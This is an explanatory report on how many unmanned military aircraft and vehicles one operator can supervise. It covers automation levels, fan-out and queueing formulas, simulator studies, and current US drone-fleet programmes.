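# Operator workload in supervising several unmanned systems in combat, and when operators call on AI assistance

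## The work of supervising several unmanned systems

An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. People operate it remotely, and most military drones have needed at least one trained operator each. Software can now fly or drive many of these machines well enough for one person to set goals for several of them, monitor them and step in when needed, which engineers call supervisory control. For more than two decades, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tried to find out how many systems one person can supervise and what kind of software help makes the job manageable. Most of their studies took place in simulators, whereas in combat the timing of the operator's work depends partly on the enemy.

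### What the operator does

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) describe controlling a single unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop is motion control, which means keeping the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and staying out of no-fly zones and threatened areas. The outermost is the mission, where the operator watches the sensors and decides how to respond to what they show. The operator also checks the aircraft's health when nothing else is pressing. When an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it. A person who has to hand-fly an aircraft therefore has little attention left for finding targets, and Cummings and colleagues link numerous crashes of the Predator, a large US drone, to operators who prioritized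 the loops in the wrong order.

When one operator supervises several aircraft, software has to take over the inner control loops, and the outer loops fill the operator's time. Within a few minutes the operator may scan the status display, redraw one aircraft's route around a newly reported air-defence site, open another's camera feed to judge whether a shape under a tree is a truck or a launcher, approve or refuse an action the software proposes, and answer a radio call. The operator then returns to the first aircraft, which has moved in the meantime.

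Much of the difficulty comes from switching attention. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, points out that many control stations split information among camera feeds, telemetry panels and flat maps, so the operator has to piece it together from memory and mentally rotate each view to fit. Routine checks also interrupt the operator. The research behind *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* started with health checks, which were then the main attention trap for drone operators because they had to remember to compare readings by hand with a manufacturer's checklist during flight.

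Some operators supervise unmanned systems while doing another job. A fighter pilot who directs drones must also fly the fighter. Roza, in *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*, quotes a historian's count of what an F-16 pilot handles even without drones: some 20 items of information on the head-up display, about 16 choices on the stick's switches, and radio calls from every jet in the air. Soldiers on the ground have a similar problem, since they want to keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on the terrain.

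Software has also sped up the delivery of information to crews. In May 2026 Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that AI tools were passing threat intelligence to the crews of MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft in the war with Iran within two to three seconds. Passing it by hand took 20 to 30 minutes, according to his testimony in Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026). Conley credited AI with saving many aircraft. Crews may now also have to replan within seconds of someone detecting a threat, rather than up to half an hour later.

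### From several people per vehicle to several vehicles per person

When Cummings and colleagues wrote, the Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two, and defence planners already wanted one operator to control several aircraft. At least one operator per aircraft is still a common requirement. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, notes that US civil rules forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It contrasts that rule with a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

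Ground forces are moving the same way. An Abrams tank has a crew of four. For the US Army's next generation of combat vehicles, Lane and Rexwinkle (2023), in *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, expected the ratio to be less than one soldier per system and to keep falling. Their count of systems includes software agents as well as robots and drones, so it overstates how many vehicles each soldier would watch, though the agents need some oversight too.

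The most prominent air programme is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from the cockpit. The Air Force wants at least 500 of them by 2032. On December 1, 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in its acquisition office, told a conference on military training and simulation that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. He said of the future connected force, "I think we risk drowning people in the data." Trevithick (2026) writes in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is unclear how many CCAs the Air Force expects one pilot to manage; past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter.

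Flight tests are still short of those numbers. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one MQ-20, a drone standing in for the future aircraft, and in October another F-22 pilot directed one of the actual CCA designs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning*. Even one drone raised questions about the controls. An executive at General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, had conceded that using a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, and for the February flight the company replaced the tablet it had used in 2025 with software aboard the fighter, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots In US Air Force*.

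The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) project goes further and aims to put one operator in charge of a mixed fleet in the air, on land and at sea. On January 13, the Defense Innovation Unit and two military partners opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for the vehicles (DIU, 2026). According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), the guidance to companies gives sample orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" and requires the display to show accurately which vehicles are in contact, so that operators do not assume they still control the others.

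On November 19 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced that it had advanced the programme. The statement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), quotes a Navy official on "capabilities that cut operator workload". Evaluators considered workload in live tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, but the department will publish results only when the contest ends, so no public figures support the claim yet. Speaking an order is quicker than clicking through menus, but it saves effort only on giving orders. The operator still has to look at the images and judge what the vehicles are doing, and voice commands may compete with the radio.

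### Workload at both ends

Task load is the number and difficulty of the tasks that reach the operator. Workload is the mental effort those tasks require of a particular person, so supervising the same four drones can take a novice far more effort than a veteran. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) defines workload as the processing resources that a task consumes.

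Situation awareness is distinct from workload and has three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator might notice that a vehicle has turned, understand that it is an air-defence launcher heading for a drone's patrol area, and foresee that the drone will be in range within two minutes. An operator with poor situation awareness may feel comfortable with the workload because they have not noticed that a drone is in trouble.

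Operators are overloaded when they receive more information than they can process. Tasks queue, and operators drop some and rush others. They usually report effort and frustration. Underload is harder to spot because performance falls without these complaints. *Low Cognitive Load and Reduced Arousal Impede Practice Effects on Executive Functioning* describes the usual account, in which people with too little to do become less aroused, their minds wander and they react more slowly.

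Researchers dispute why long, monotonous watching hurts performance. Some hold that it drains mental resources, which would make it a form of overload. Others say that boredom pulls attention away from the task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* supports the boredom account with experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and others in which they reported more off-task thought as time went on. In *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, a study of strategy-game players, 19 of 36 said in interviews that the easy, repetitive versions left them bored, drowsy or tired, though the researchers did not measure boredom directly. The evidence shows that dull tasks can hurt performance, but none of these people were supervising drones, so it is unclear how quickly this would happen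 to an operator with a mission at stake.

The dispute matters for design because designers need to know whether giving a bored operator more to do will help. A drone supervisor can have too little to do and then too much on the same flight, when an uneventful hour of transit is followed by a contact that brings many tasks at once. An operator whose attention drifted in transit starts the contact with a poor sense of where the aircraft are, and has to work that out while handling the new tasks.

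### How much the machine does

In teleoperation, a person steers continuously, as when a pilot flies a single drone by remote control using its camera feed. In the F-22 test with the MQ-20, the pilot used supervisory control, ordering a combat air patrol that software on the drone then flew. Swarm Forge, a Pentagon experiment in January 2026, involved more autonomy. Four drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. One person designated the targets and the software handled the rest, according to Auterion, the contractor that supplied it. A human still made the most important decision, so "autonomy" here describes how much the machines did between orders.

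Researchers use finer scales. Cummings and colleagues condensed a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 into six levels:

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing | All decisions and actions |
| II | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| III | Offers a narrowed selection | Choosing and acting |
| IV | Suggests one action and carries it out on approval (management by consent) | Saying yes or no |
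| V | Suggests one action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time (management by exception) | A veto |
| VI | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

One system can operate at different levels for different loops, for instance VI for flying and IV for choosing targets. At level IV the system needs the operator's approval to act, while at level V it acts unless the operator vetoes it. In the Iraq war the US Patriot air-defence system ran at level V, with about 15 seconds for a veto, and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Besides the short time for a veto, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training. Cummings and colleagues also blame automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it.

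Higher levels of automation do seem to let one person supervise more vehicles. Across the studies that Cummings and colleagues compared, operators managed four or five aircraft when they had some navigation help and approved each suggested action, and eight to twelve vehicles when automation was higher. The comparison is weak evidence for any particular number, because they assigned the levels afterwards to simulations built for other purposes. The kind of vehicle also changed along with the level of automation, since the figures of eight and twelve came from one-way munitions and cruise missiles, which leave an operator little to do in flight.

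### Starting the assistance and following it

AI assistance here means software that takes over a task, recommends an action or directs attention. Suppose a sergeant in the back of an armoured vehicle is running four drones over a village. One loses its satellite signal, another sends a picture of what may be an anti-tank team, and the company commander radios to ask for a position. She presses a key that hands route planning for the two quiet drones to the software, and turns to the picture. Pressing the key is invocation, which means starting the assistance. A minute later the software proposes new routes and she accepts them without opening the map. Her acceptance is an example of dependence, which is how far an operator follows assistance that is already running.

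The planner is adaptable automation because the sergeant switches it on and off herself. It would be adaptive automation if the control station estimated her workload from her eye movements and unanswered messages, and started the planner when the estimate passed a threshold. Either way, she decides how much to depend on it, since she can check every route or accept them all unchecked. Counting accepted recommendations doesn't show whether operators would have switched the software on. Much confusion in this field comes from treating dependence on the software and the decision to switch it on as the same thing.

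Leaving operators to turn on automation themselves gives them one more decision to make. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review, warn that this decision intrudes on pilots who already have too much to do. Operators must also judge their own capacity correctly when they have the least attention to spare. Adaptive automation removes that burden and can guard against underload as well as overload, as *SAHRTA* (2020), a design for human-robot teams, proposes. But the crew then has to trust a machine's estimate of a person's state, and a planner that starts unasked can surprise the operator.

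Designers of such a crew have to decide how many systems to assign to each operator. Researchers call the largest number one person can supervise to an acceptable standard "fan-out". It depends on the level of automation and on how closely tasks cluster in time, so a figure from a quiet patrol will be misleading. The designers also need a way to measure the operator's workload during the mission, a rule for who starts the assistance, and a decision about which tasks the software takes over and at what level. Finally, they have to test the whole arrangement, including moments when two drones need decisions during a radio call.

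## Estimating how many systems one operator can supervise

The usual estimate of fan-out starts with one vehicle. Its neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an accepted standard, and its interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, draw this as a timeline. The operator helps the vehicle for one interaction time, leaves it alone for one neglect time, and then has to come back. Meanwhile the operator can help other vehicles, and the number that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Counting the first vehicle as well gives the formula that Olsen and colleagues proposed for ground robots in 2003:

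fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a reconnaissance drone can fly for 120 seconds without help and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. Dividing 120 by 30 and adding 1 gives five drones. An operator who spends 30 seconds on each of the five gets back to the first after 150 seconds, exactly when it needs attention again.

Designers can raise the estimate to nine drones by doubling the neglect time with a better autopilot or by halving the interaction time with better controls. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military swarms, explains that sending one order to several vehicles also shortens the interaction time per vehicle. If one 30-second order serves three drones, the interaction time is 10 seconds per drone and the formula gives 13 drones.

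The arithmetic holds only under conditions that no crew meets. Nehme and Cummings name three: every vehicle gets help immediately, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and the operator always picks the right vehicle. The vehicles also have to be identical and work independently. In the example, the operator with five drones is busy for all 150 seconds and has no time to answer the radio.

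### Counting the time vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, made the estimate more realistic by including wait time, which is how long a vehicle that needs attention goes without it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or wait while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do, as when a drone keeps circling until its new route arrives. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which can last from seconds to minutes and happens to bored operators as well as busy ones. Cummings and Mitchell count deciding as part of the interaction time, so the wait time in the formula includes only queueing and not noticing.

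If each drone in the example waits an average of 30 seconds before the operator turns to it, the estimate falls from five drones to three (120 / 60 + 1). Faster controls also help less once waiting is counted. Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds raised the first estimate from five to nine, but it raises this one only from three to 3.7, which is still three whole drones.

Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. It rests on averages, and a drone that waits 30 seconds on average may sometimes wait two minutes, which near an air-defence site may be long enough to lose it. Wait time also tends to grow with the number of vehicles, so a wait time measured in a trial with two drones is probably too low for five. The result also depends on the standard of flying a commander accepts, because a lower standard gives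 the same crew a longer neglect time and so a higher fan-out.

### The 2008 experiment

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting changes the estimate by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Nine were cadets or serving officers, nine had some piloting experience, and none had operated a drone in service. The aircraft flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator rerouted them when threat areas appeared or moved, armed and fired weapons within set time windows, scheduled damage checks, and answered text questions from a simulated superior. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

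Each participant worked with one of four versions of the scheduling display, so only three people used each version:

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed target and arrival times in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended schedule changes |
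| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times from mouse clicks and the simulator's records. On average, operators took 81.5 seconds to decide on a solution and send it, vehicles in a queue waited 35 seconds, and vehicles whose trouble the operator had not noticed waited 263.7 seconds. Unnoticed trouble accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the sessions with seven events and 72% in those with 13. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

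For the harder sessions, including waiting time lowered the capacity estimates by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the display. The 36% drop came from the superactive version, in which the computer handled arming and firing. Operators still had to notice when a route needed changing, and they sometimes missed it.

The active version did unexpectedly badly. Its users fixated on the busy periods the computer predicted and kept asking to move target times, and they lost track of the aircraft while improving the schedule. Their vehicles spent as long in queues as those of people who had only the table. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling their four aircraft.

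Each version had only three operators, and the standard deviation for unnoticed problems, 239.7 seconds, was nearly as large as the mean. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, which shortened the aircraft's neglect times but not the time a person needs to think. Because the software counted inactivity as failure to notice, it may have misclassified some operators who were thinking. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how a real crew would perform. Still, the gap between 264 seconds for unnoticed problems and 35 seconds for queues is large enough to suggest that a display that makes problems obvious may add more capacity than one that speeds up commands.

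### How well the formulas predict

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, checked the formulas against people's results. Twelve people sent two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. To pick up an object, they had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying an object on camera. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but they also lost more robots when they had six or eight. The best number was between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

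The original formula's estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots in the session, because neglect time depended on the operator as well as the robot. People with two robots had time to keep adjusting their routes, which shortened neglect time, while people with eight left them alone. The version with wait time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. None of the methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently gave an estimate of four to six robots.

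The formula is supposed to give an upper limit, so its estimate should not fall below the best number of vehicles. One likely cause is double counting, because while one drone waits in a queue, the operator is busy with another, and the formula already includes that work as interaction time. The two formulas are therefore most useful for choosing which team sizes to try. A planner can measure the times in a trial with about as many vehicles as the unit intends to use, calculate both estimates, and then test team sizes around them.

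Nehme and Cummings also describe plotting the cost of the whole mission against the number of aircraft. The crew misses targets if it has too few aircraft, and the cost of operating them outweighs the gain if it has too many. From the plot, a commander can see the range of acceptable team sizes and how much the mission would lose by moving outside it.

### Adding vehicles and mixing types

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which 15 active-duty drone pilots controlled one, three and five simulated Reapers in separate 40-minute sessions. The pilots sent the aircraft to circle over areas of interest for four or five minutes and timed each visit with an on-screen stopwatch. They also did two camera tasks and steered clear of other air traffic, with six scripted conflicts in every session.

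| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 2.94 | 9.31 | 12.69 |
| Missions per aircraft | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Extra circling after the required time | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Conflicts that ended with aircraft too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |

Three aircraft did slightly more than three times the work of one, but the fourth and fifth added only about 1.7 missions each. Pilots reacted to a single traffic alert about as fast with five aircraft as with one. When two alerts came together, pilots took about 30 seconds to deal with the aircraft they were not looking at, compared with 15 seconds when only that aircraft had an alert. The extra circling and time off course came from tasks that had no alarm, such as moving an aircraft on when its time was up. That fits the 2008 finding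 that the most time was lost to unnoticed problems. The pilots said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most.

*FleetScape* tested larger fleets, with six experienced pilots using its display to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to ask about the drones' status, and the pilots' average score fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. Workload on a ten-point scale rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33. Each drone covered about 40 inspection points in a fleet of five and 32 in a fleet of 15, though part of that drop may be because the 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 points and had little left to do. With 15, pilots mostly stopped improving the plan and dealt only with alerts. One said he would be comfortable with five, that ten would be pushing it, and that he would fly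 15 only in a simulator.

The number also depends on what the operator has to do with each vehicle. In the research behind *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced military operators could monitor the health of up to 15 aircraft but could manage the missions and cameras of only three. Better displays accounted for much of the 15-aircraft figure. With the manual checklist, five reservists took five minutes to check each of five aircraft, and they could not imagine adding a sixth. The designers then put all the aircraft on one screen and marked each value as normal, warning or fault. With up to ten aircraft on this display, checking each one took two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds.

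Mixing vehicle types makes the estimate harder because the operator has to switch between different kinds of task and decide which vehicle matters more. *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance* compared four combinations of one or two drones with one or two ground vehicles. With more vehicles, the 16 operators took longer to finish a search, reported higher workload, and used the vehicles no better. Nehme and Cummings found in computer simulations of mixed teams that a mix can help or hurt, depending on whether it makes the operator more or less busy. For example, an operator with two camera drones that need constant attention could gain from replacing one with a ground sensor that rarely needs any. A plain fan-out formula cannot capture this because it uses only one neglect time and one interaction time for all vehicles.

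### Vehicles or exceptions

Some researchers think that workload in highly automated systems depends on exceptions, the events that the software cannot handle alone, rather than on the number of vehicles. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested this idea with pilots for Wing, a drone delivery company. In hour-long simulations, each pilot supervised 25 to 30 drones in flight in one session and 80 to 100 in another. A crewed aircraft approached, then two did, and then the weather turned bad. Workload estimates from wearable sensors did not differ significantly between the two sessions.

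Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that these "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse. The eye-tracking data for the busiest condition came from six pilots, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference. Every pilot also flew the large fleet second, after an hour's practice. More importantly, both sessions had the same number of scripted events, though the details differed, with high winds in one and low cloud in the other. The experiment therefore mainly shows that extra drones have little effect on pilots if they bring no extra events.

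The other experiments are consistent with that interpretation. The NASA pilots had six conflicts regardless of how many aircraft they flew, and their reactions to single alerts barely changed. Their circling times got worse because each aircraft added a timer to watch. In the *FleetScape* trials, satellite navigation failures increased with fleet size, and operators became less aware of the drones.

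The number of vehicles still matters because each one can produce exceptions. Ten drones that each need a person every ten minutes produce one request a minute, as do 60 drones that each need a person once an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, the operator is busy half the time with either fleet. Planners can therefore set fleet size by estimating how often each kind of vehicle will need help, and a unit should not expect to add vehicles unless it can reduce the requests.

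However, estimates based on average workload can be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar calculation for robots that practise tasks on their own and occasionally need a person. Ten of them would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. Extending the calculation suggests that one person could look after more than 30 robots on the most demanding task and more than 100 on the easiest. But *Reverse to Advance* warns that its averages do not set an upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Its figures also come from measurements on a single robot.

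In combat, one cause can produce exceptions for every vehicle at once. A jammer may cut the signals of all the drones in a valley, and a new missile launcher may force several of them to change route. Exception rates from peacetime flying are a poor guide to such moments. According to the m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025), Adams told a July 2025 meeting that the need to communicate drove workload more than the number of aircraft did. The group brings together officials, companies and researchers who want one crew to fly several aircraft. A US Army official at the meeting described soldiers who must manage drones alongside other jobs while an enemy jams their links. Civil operators have fewer such problems, yet European delivery and inspection flights typically have one person for four aircraft, though some reach ten. Two pilots flew 600 drones in a show, helped by four observers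 and a project manager, but drones in such shows follow a set programme and rarely need a person to make decisions about any one of them.

### Spare capacity and a second operator

An operator whose average workload already fills all their time cannot handle a burst of exceptions. Several studies have found that performance drops markedly when operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the example without waiting, the operator would be busy 100% of the time with five drones, 80% with four and 60% with three, so this limit also gives a maximum of three.

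Spare time can improve ordinary work too, according to Whetten, Goodrich and Guo in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. They simulated robots whose performance rises while an operator helps them and decays while the operator looks elsewhere. An operator at full capacity reaches each robot only when its performance has fallen to the minimum, while one with spare time can return earlier and keep it working well. Total output peaked when operators used about half their capacity, which in that model meant five robots instead of ten. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of one half depends on the model's settings, and the model leaves out errors and the burden of switching between robots. The case for spare capacity is strongest for vehicles whose work degrades gradually, such as a camera drone drifting off its target, because a drone that follows its route well without help gains nothing from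 an early visit.

Adding a second operator is another way to create spare capacity. Whetten and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 16 people working alone and 32 working in pairs used simulated robots to find bombs and mines. Each member of a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. In the harder version, with 14 robots, pair members answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported 27% less time pressure than people working alone. But a pair found only about 30 mines, against 28 for one person, partly because the easy mines ran out. Pairs found more mines when one member concentrated on the mine-sweeping robots.

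Operators who share vehicles have the added work of coordinating with each other. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, teams generally outperformed a single operator, but one person seemed to do better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped. Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023) write in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew* that how to divide the work is still an open question. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study how the work of coordinating grows when several operators share several remotely piloted aircraft.

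Early experience suggests that operators' roles should be settled before the flight. A European air-traffic official told the m:N Working Group that adding a second operator had caused confusion in some operations where the roles were unclear. NASA's Langley Research Center plans to pass an aircraft in trouble to another operator, who can concentrate on it while the first keeps the healthy ones. This works only if the second operator has spare capacity at that moment.

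## Allowing for combat events that arrive together

Average workload over an hour is a poor predictor of workload in the busiest five minutes. In combat, long lulls alternate with short bursts in which an ambush or a jammer affects several vehicles at once. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar burst in a civilian setting on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests a check from remote staff before going ahead. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog and slowed responses. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and the disruption included a 40-minute delay to an ambulance, according to the San Francisco County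 Transportation Authority.

### The operator as a server with a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a way to calculate such delays. It treats tasks as customers and the operator as the only clerk. Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, a 2025 NASA paper, applied it to a pilot who makes radio calls on behalf of several air taxis. They used these quantities:

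- The arrival rate, λ, is how many tasks reach the operator per unit of time.
- The service rate, μ, is how many tasks the operator could finish in that time without ever being idle. If a task takes 30 seconds on average, μ is two per minute.
- Utilization, ρ, is λ/μ, the share of the time in which the operator is busy.
- The mean wait is λ / (μ(μ − λ)), the average time a task spends in the queue before the operator starts on it.

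The last formula is easier to use when written as the average task time multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ). The table applies it to 30-second tasks. The table's last column uses a formula that *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory* (DiVita, Morris and Osga, 2005) gives for the same kind of queue.

| Tasks per hour | Utilization | Mean wait | Share of the time with six or more tasks on hand |
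|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 s | 2% |
| 84 | 70% | 70 s | 12% |
| 108 | 90% | 270 s | 53% |

Increasing the load from 60 tasks an hour to 84 adds 40 seconds to the mean wait, and increasing it from 84 to 108 adds another 200 seconds. The wait grows faster at higher loads because an operator can clear a backlog only in time that new tasks don't fill, which is 30 seconds of every minute at 50% utilization and six seconds at 90%.

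Saephan and Sadler list four assumptions behind the formula: tasks arrive and finish at random, the times involved follow an exponential distribution, there is one operator, and the queue can grow without limit. In an exponential distribution, many gaps between tasks are short and a few are long, and the time since the last task doesn't help predict when the next will come. In combat it does help, because the first shot usually means that more tasks are on the way. The formula also describes the long-run average at a steady arrival rate. DiVita and colleagues, who modelled a Navy air-defence operator, found that the arrival rate changed during their scenarios, and conceded that they were on "shakier ground" in assuming random arrivals. The queue also cannot grow without limit in combat, because some tasks expire, for example when a drone is hit before the operator can give it a new route.

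The mean wait also depends on how much task times vary. If every task took exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait at 70% utilization would be 35 seconds. It is 70 seconds in the table because an exponential distribution includes some very long tasks that hold up everything behind them. Mixed fleets are likely to have this problem. In *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme (2009) used a queueing simulation of one operator with several types of vehicle and found that average waits got worse once differences in service time exceeded 40%.

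The NASA paper shows how long a queue can grow even in orderly civil traffic. Saephan and Sadler took their timings from an earlier experiment in which 12 licensed pilots made the radio calls for four or 12 simulated air taxis, at around 14 seconds a call. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size from four to 12. Utilization rose from 28% with four aircraft to 80% with 12, and the estimated mean wait rose from 6 seconds to 56 seconds. In one run with 12 aircraft, the pilot would have had to talk for 11 and a half minutes without a break.

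Runs with the same number of aircraft had about the same number of calls, but the calls came at different times. Saephan and Sadler plotted the queue for nine selected runs. Those with the lowest utilization had dense clusters of calls separated by long idle periods, and their longest queues were often longer than those of runs with moderate utilization. Nine runs are only an illustration, but they show that long queues can form even when average utilization is low. The simulation also included no time for switching between calls, which the paper describes as the best case.

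### Six events at once

Suppose an operator's only work in an hour comes from one contact, which produces six 30-second tasks at the same moment. The operator starts on one immediately. The others wait 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 seconds, so the mean wait across all six is 75 seconds. The operator is busy for three minutes, or 5% of the hour. At that utilization, the standard formula predicts a mean wait of about 1.6 seconds.

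When tasks of equal length arrive together, the last one waits for all the others, and the average wait is half of the last task's wait. With 12 events, the last waits 330 seconds. The total time vehicles spend waiting grows faster than the number of events, from 450 seconds with six events to 1,980 with 12.

Planners can also work backward from the longest wait they can accept. If a drone can safely wait 90 seconds, one operator with 30-second tasks can handle four simultaneous events (90 / 30 + 1). This is the basic fan-out formula with the longest tolerable wait in place of neglect time. The result is a limit on simultaneous events, so the fleet can be larger than four only if planners are confident that a single cause won't affect more than four vehicles.

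Dividing the burst between two operators who are both free cuts the longest wait from 150 seconds to 60, while halving the length of each task would cut it to 75. With one operator, taking five seconds to get oriented before each new task raises the longest wait to 175 seconds. If the operator takes a minute to notice the burst, every wait grows by a minute and the average becomes 135 seconds.

Handling urgent tasks first shortens their wait, but it can't shorten the average wait when all tasks take equally long. DiVita and colleagues worked out the waits for a queue in which urgent tasks go to the front but don't interrupt the task in hand. If the operator is again at 70% utilization with tasks averaging 30 seconds, and urgent tasks account for 20 of those 70 percentage points, urgent tasks wait about 26 seconds and routine ones about 88. The average wait is still 70 seconds. The gain depends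 on the operator knowing which tasks are urgent, and finding that out takes time when many tasks arrive together.

The order in which operators should help vehicles sometimes depends on how the vehicles affect each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult when the system treats each car as a separate case. Drones that share a radio relay or a narrow air corridor could cause the same problem.

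An operator also has work that never appears in the queue. DiVita and colleagues had their simulated operator look at other displays, such as the tactical map, whenever the task list was empty, and finish looking before starting a new task. If those looks average 20 seconds and, like the task times, are exponentially distributed, they add 20 seconds to the mean wait. In a quiet period, they delay tasks much more than the queue does. At 10% utilization, 30-second tasks would wait an average of about three seconds for other tasks and 20 seconds for the operator to finish looking at other displays. DiVita and colleagues report that their queueing models predicted a real operator's performance effectively, but they tested them on the work of one operator in an air-defence team, whose display listed the tasks. An operator who has to find the tasks would probably do worse.

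### How firm the 70% and 40% limits are

Planners often aim to keep an operator's utilization between 40% and 70%. In the NASA simulation, that range corresponds to between six and 10 air taxis. The evidence for the upper limit is much better than for the lower one.

Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (2011), trace the 70% limit to a 1978 queueing study of air traffic controllers by Schmidt, in which the average delay rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%. This rise follows from the arithmetic of queues. With the 30-second tasks above, the mean wait increases smoothly from 56 to 90 seconds over the same range. Evidence about human performance came later. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that performance fell significantly when operators redirecting cruise missiles exceeded 70% utilization, and a 2010 study found the same effect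 in operators using planning software to control several drones. Lee and colleagues call the finding robust, but Cummings led both experiments, so independent confirmation would be useful.

Lee and colleagues object instead that average utilization does not show when the work happens. An operator can reach 70% over 20 minutes by working for 14 minutes and resting for six, or by twice working for seven and resting for three. In their experiment, 28 students with no experience of air traffic control set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions. Breaks lasted from about eight to 30 seconds, and the work periods between them were set so that every pattern came to about 90% utilization. Error rates were between 33% and 35%, with no significant difference between patterns. Errors also did not build up from one work period to the next, which suggests that even short breaks let people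 start afresh.

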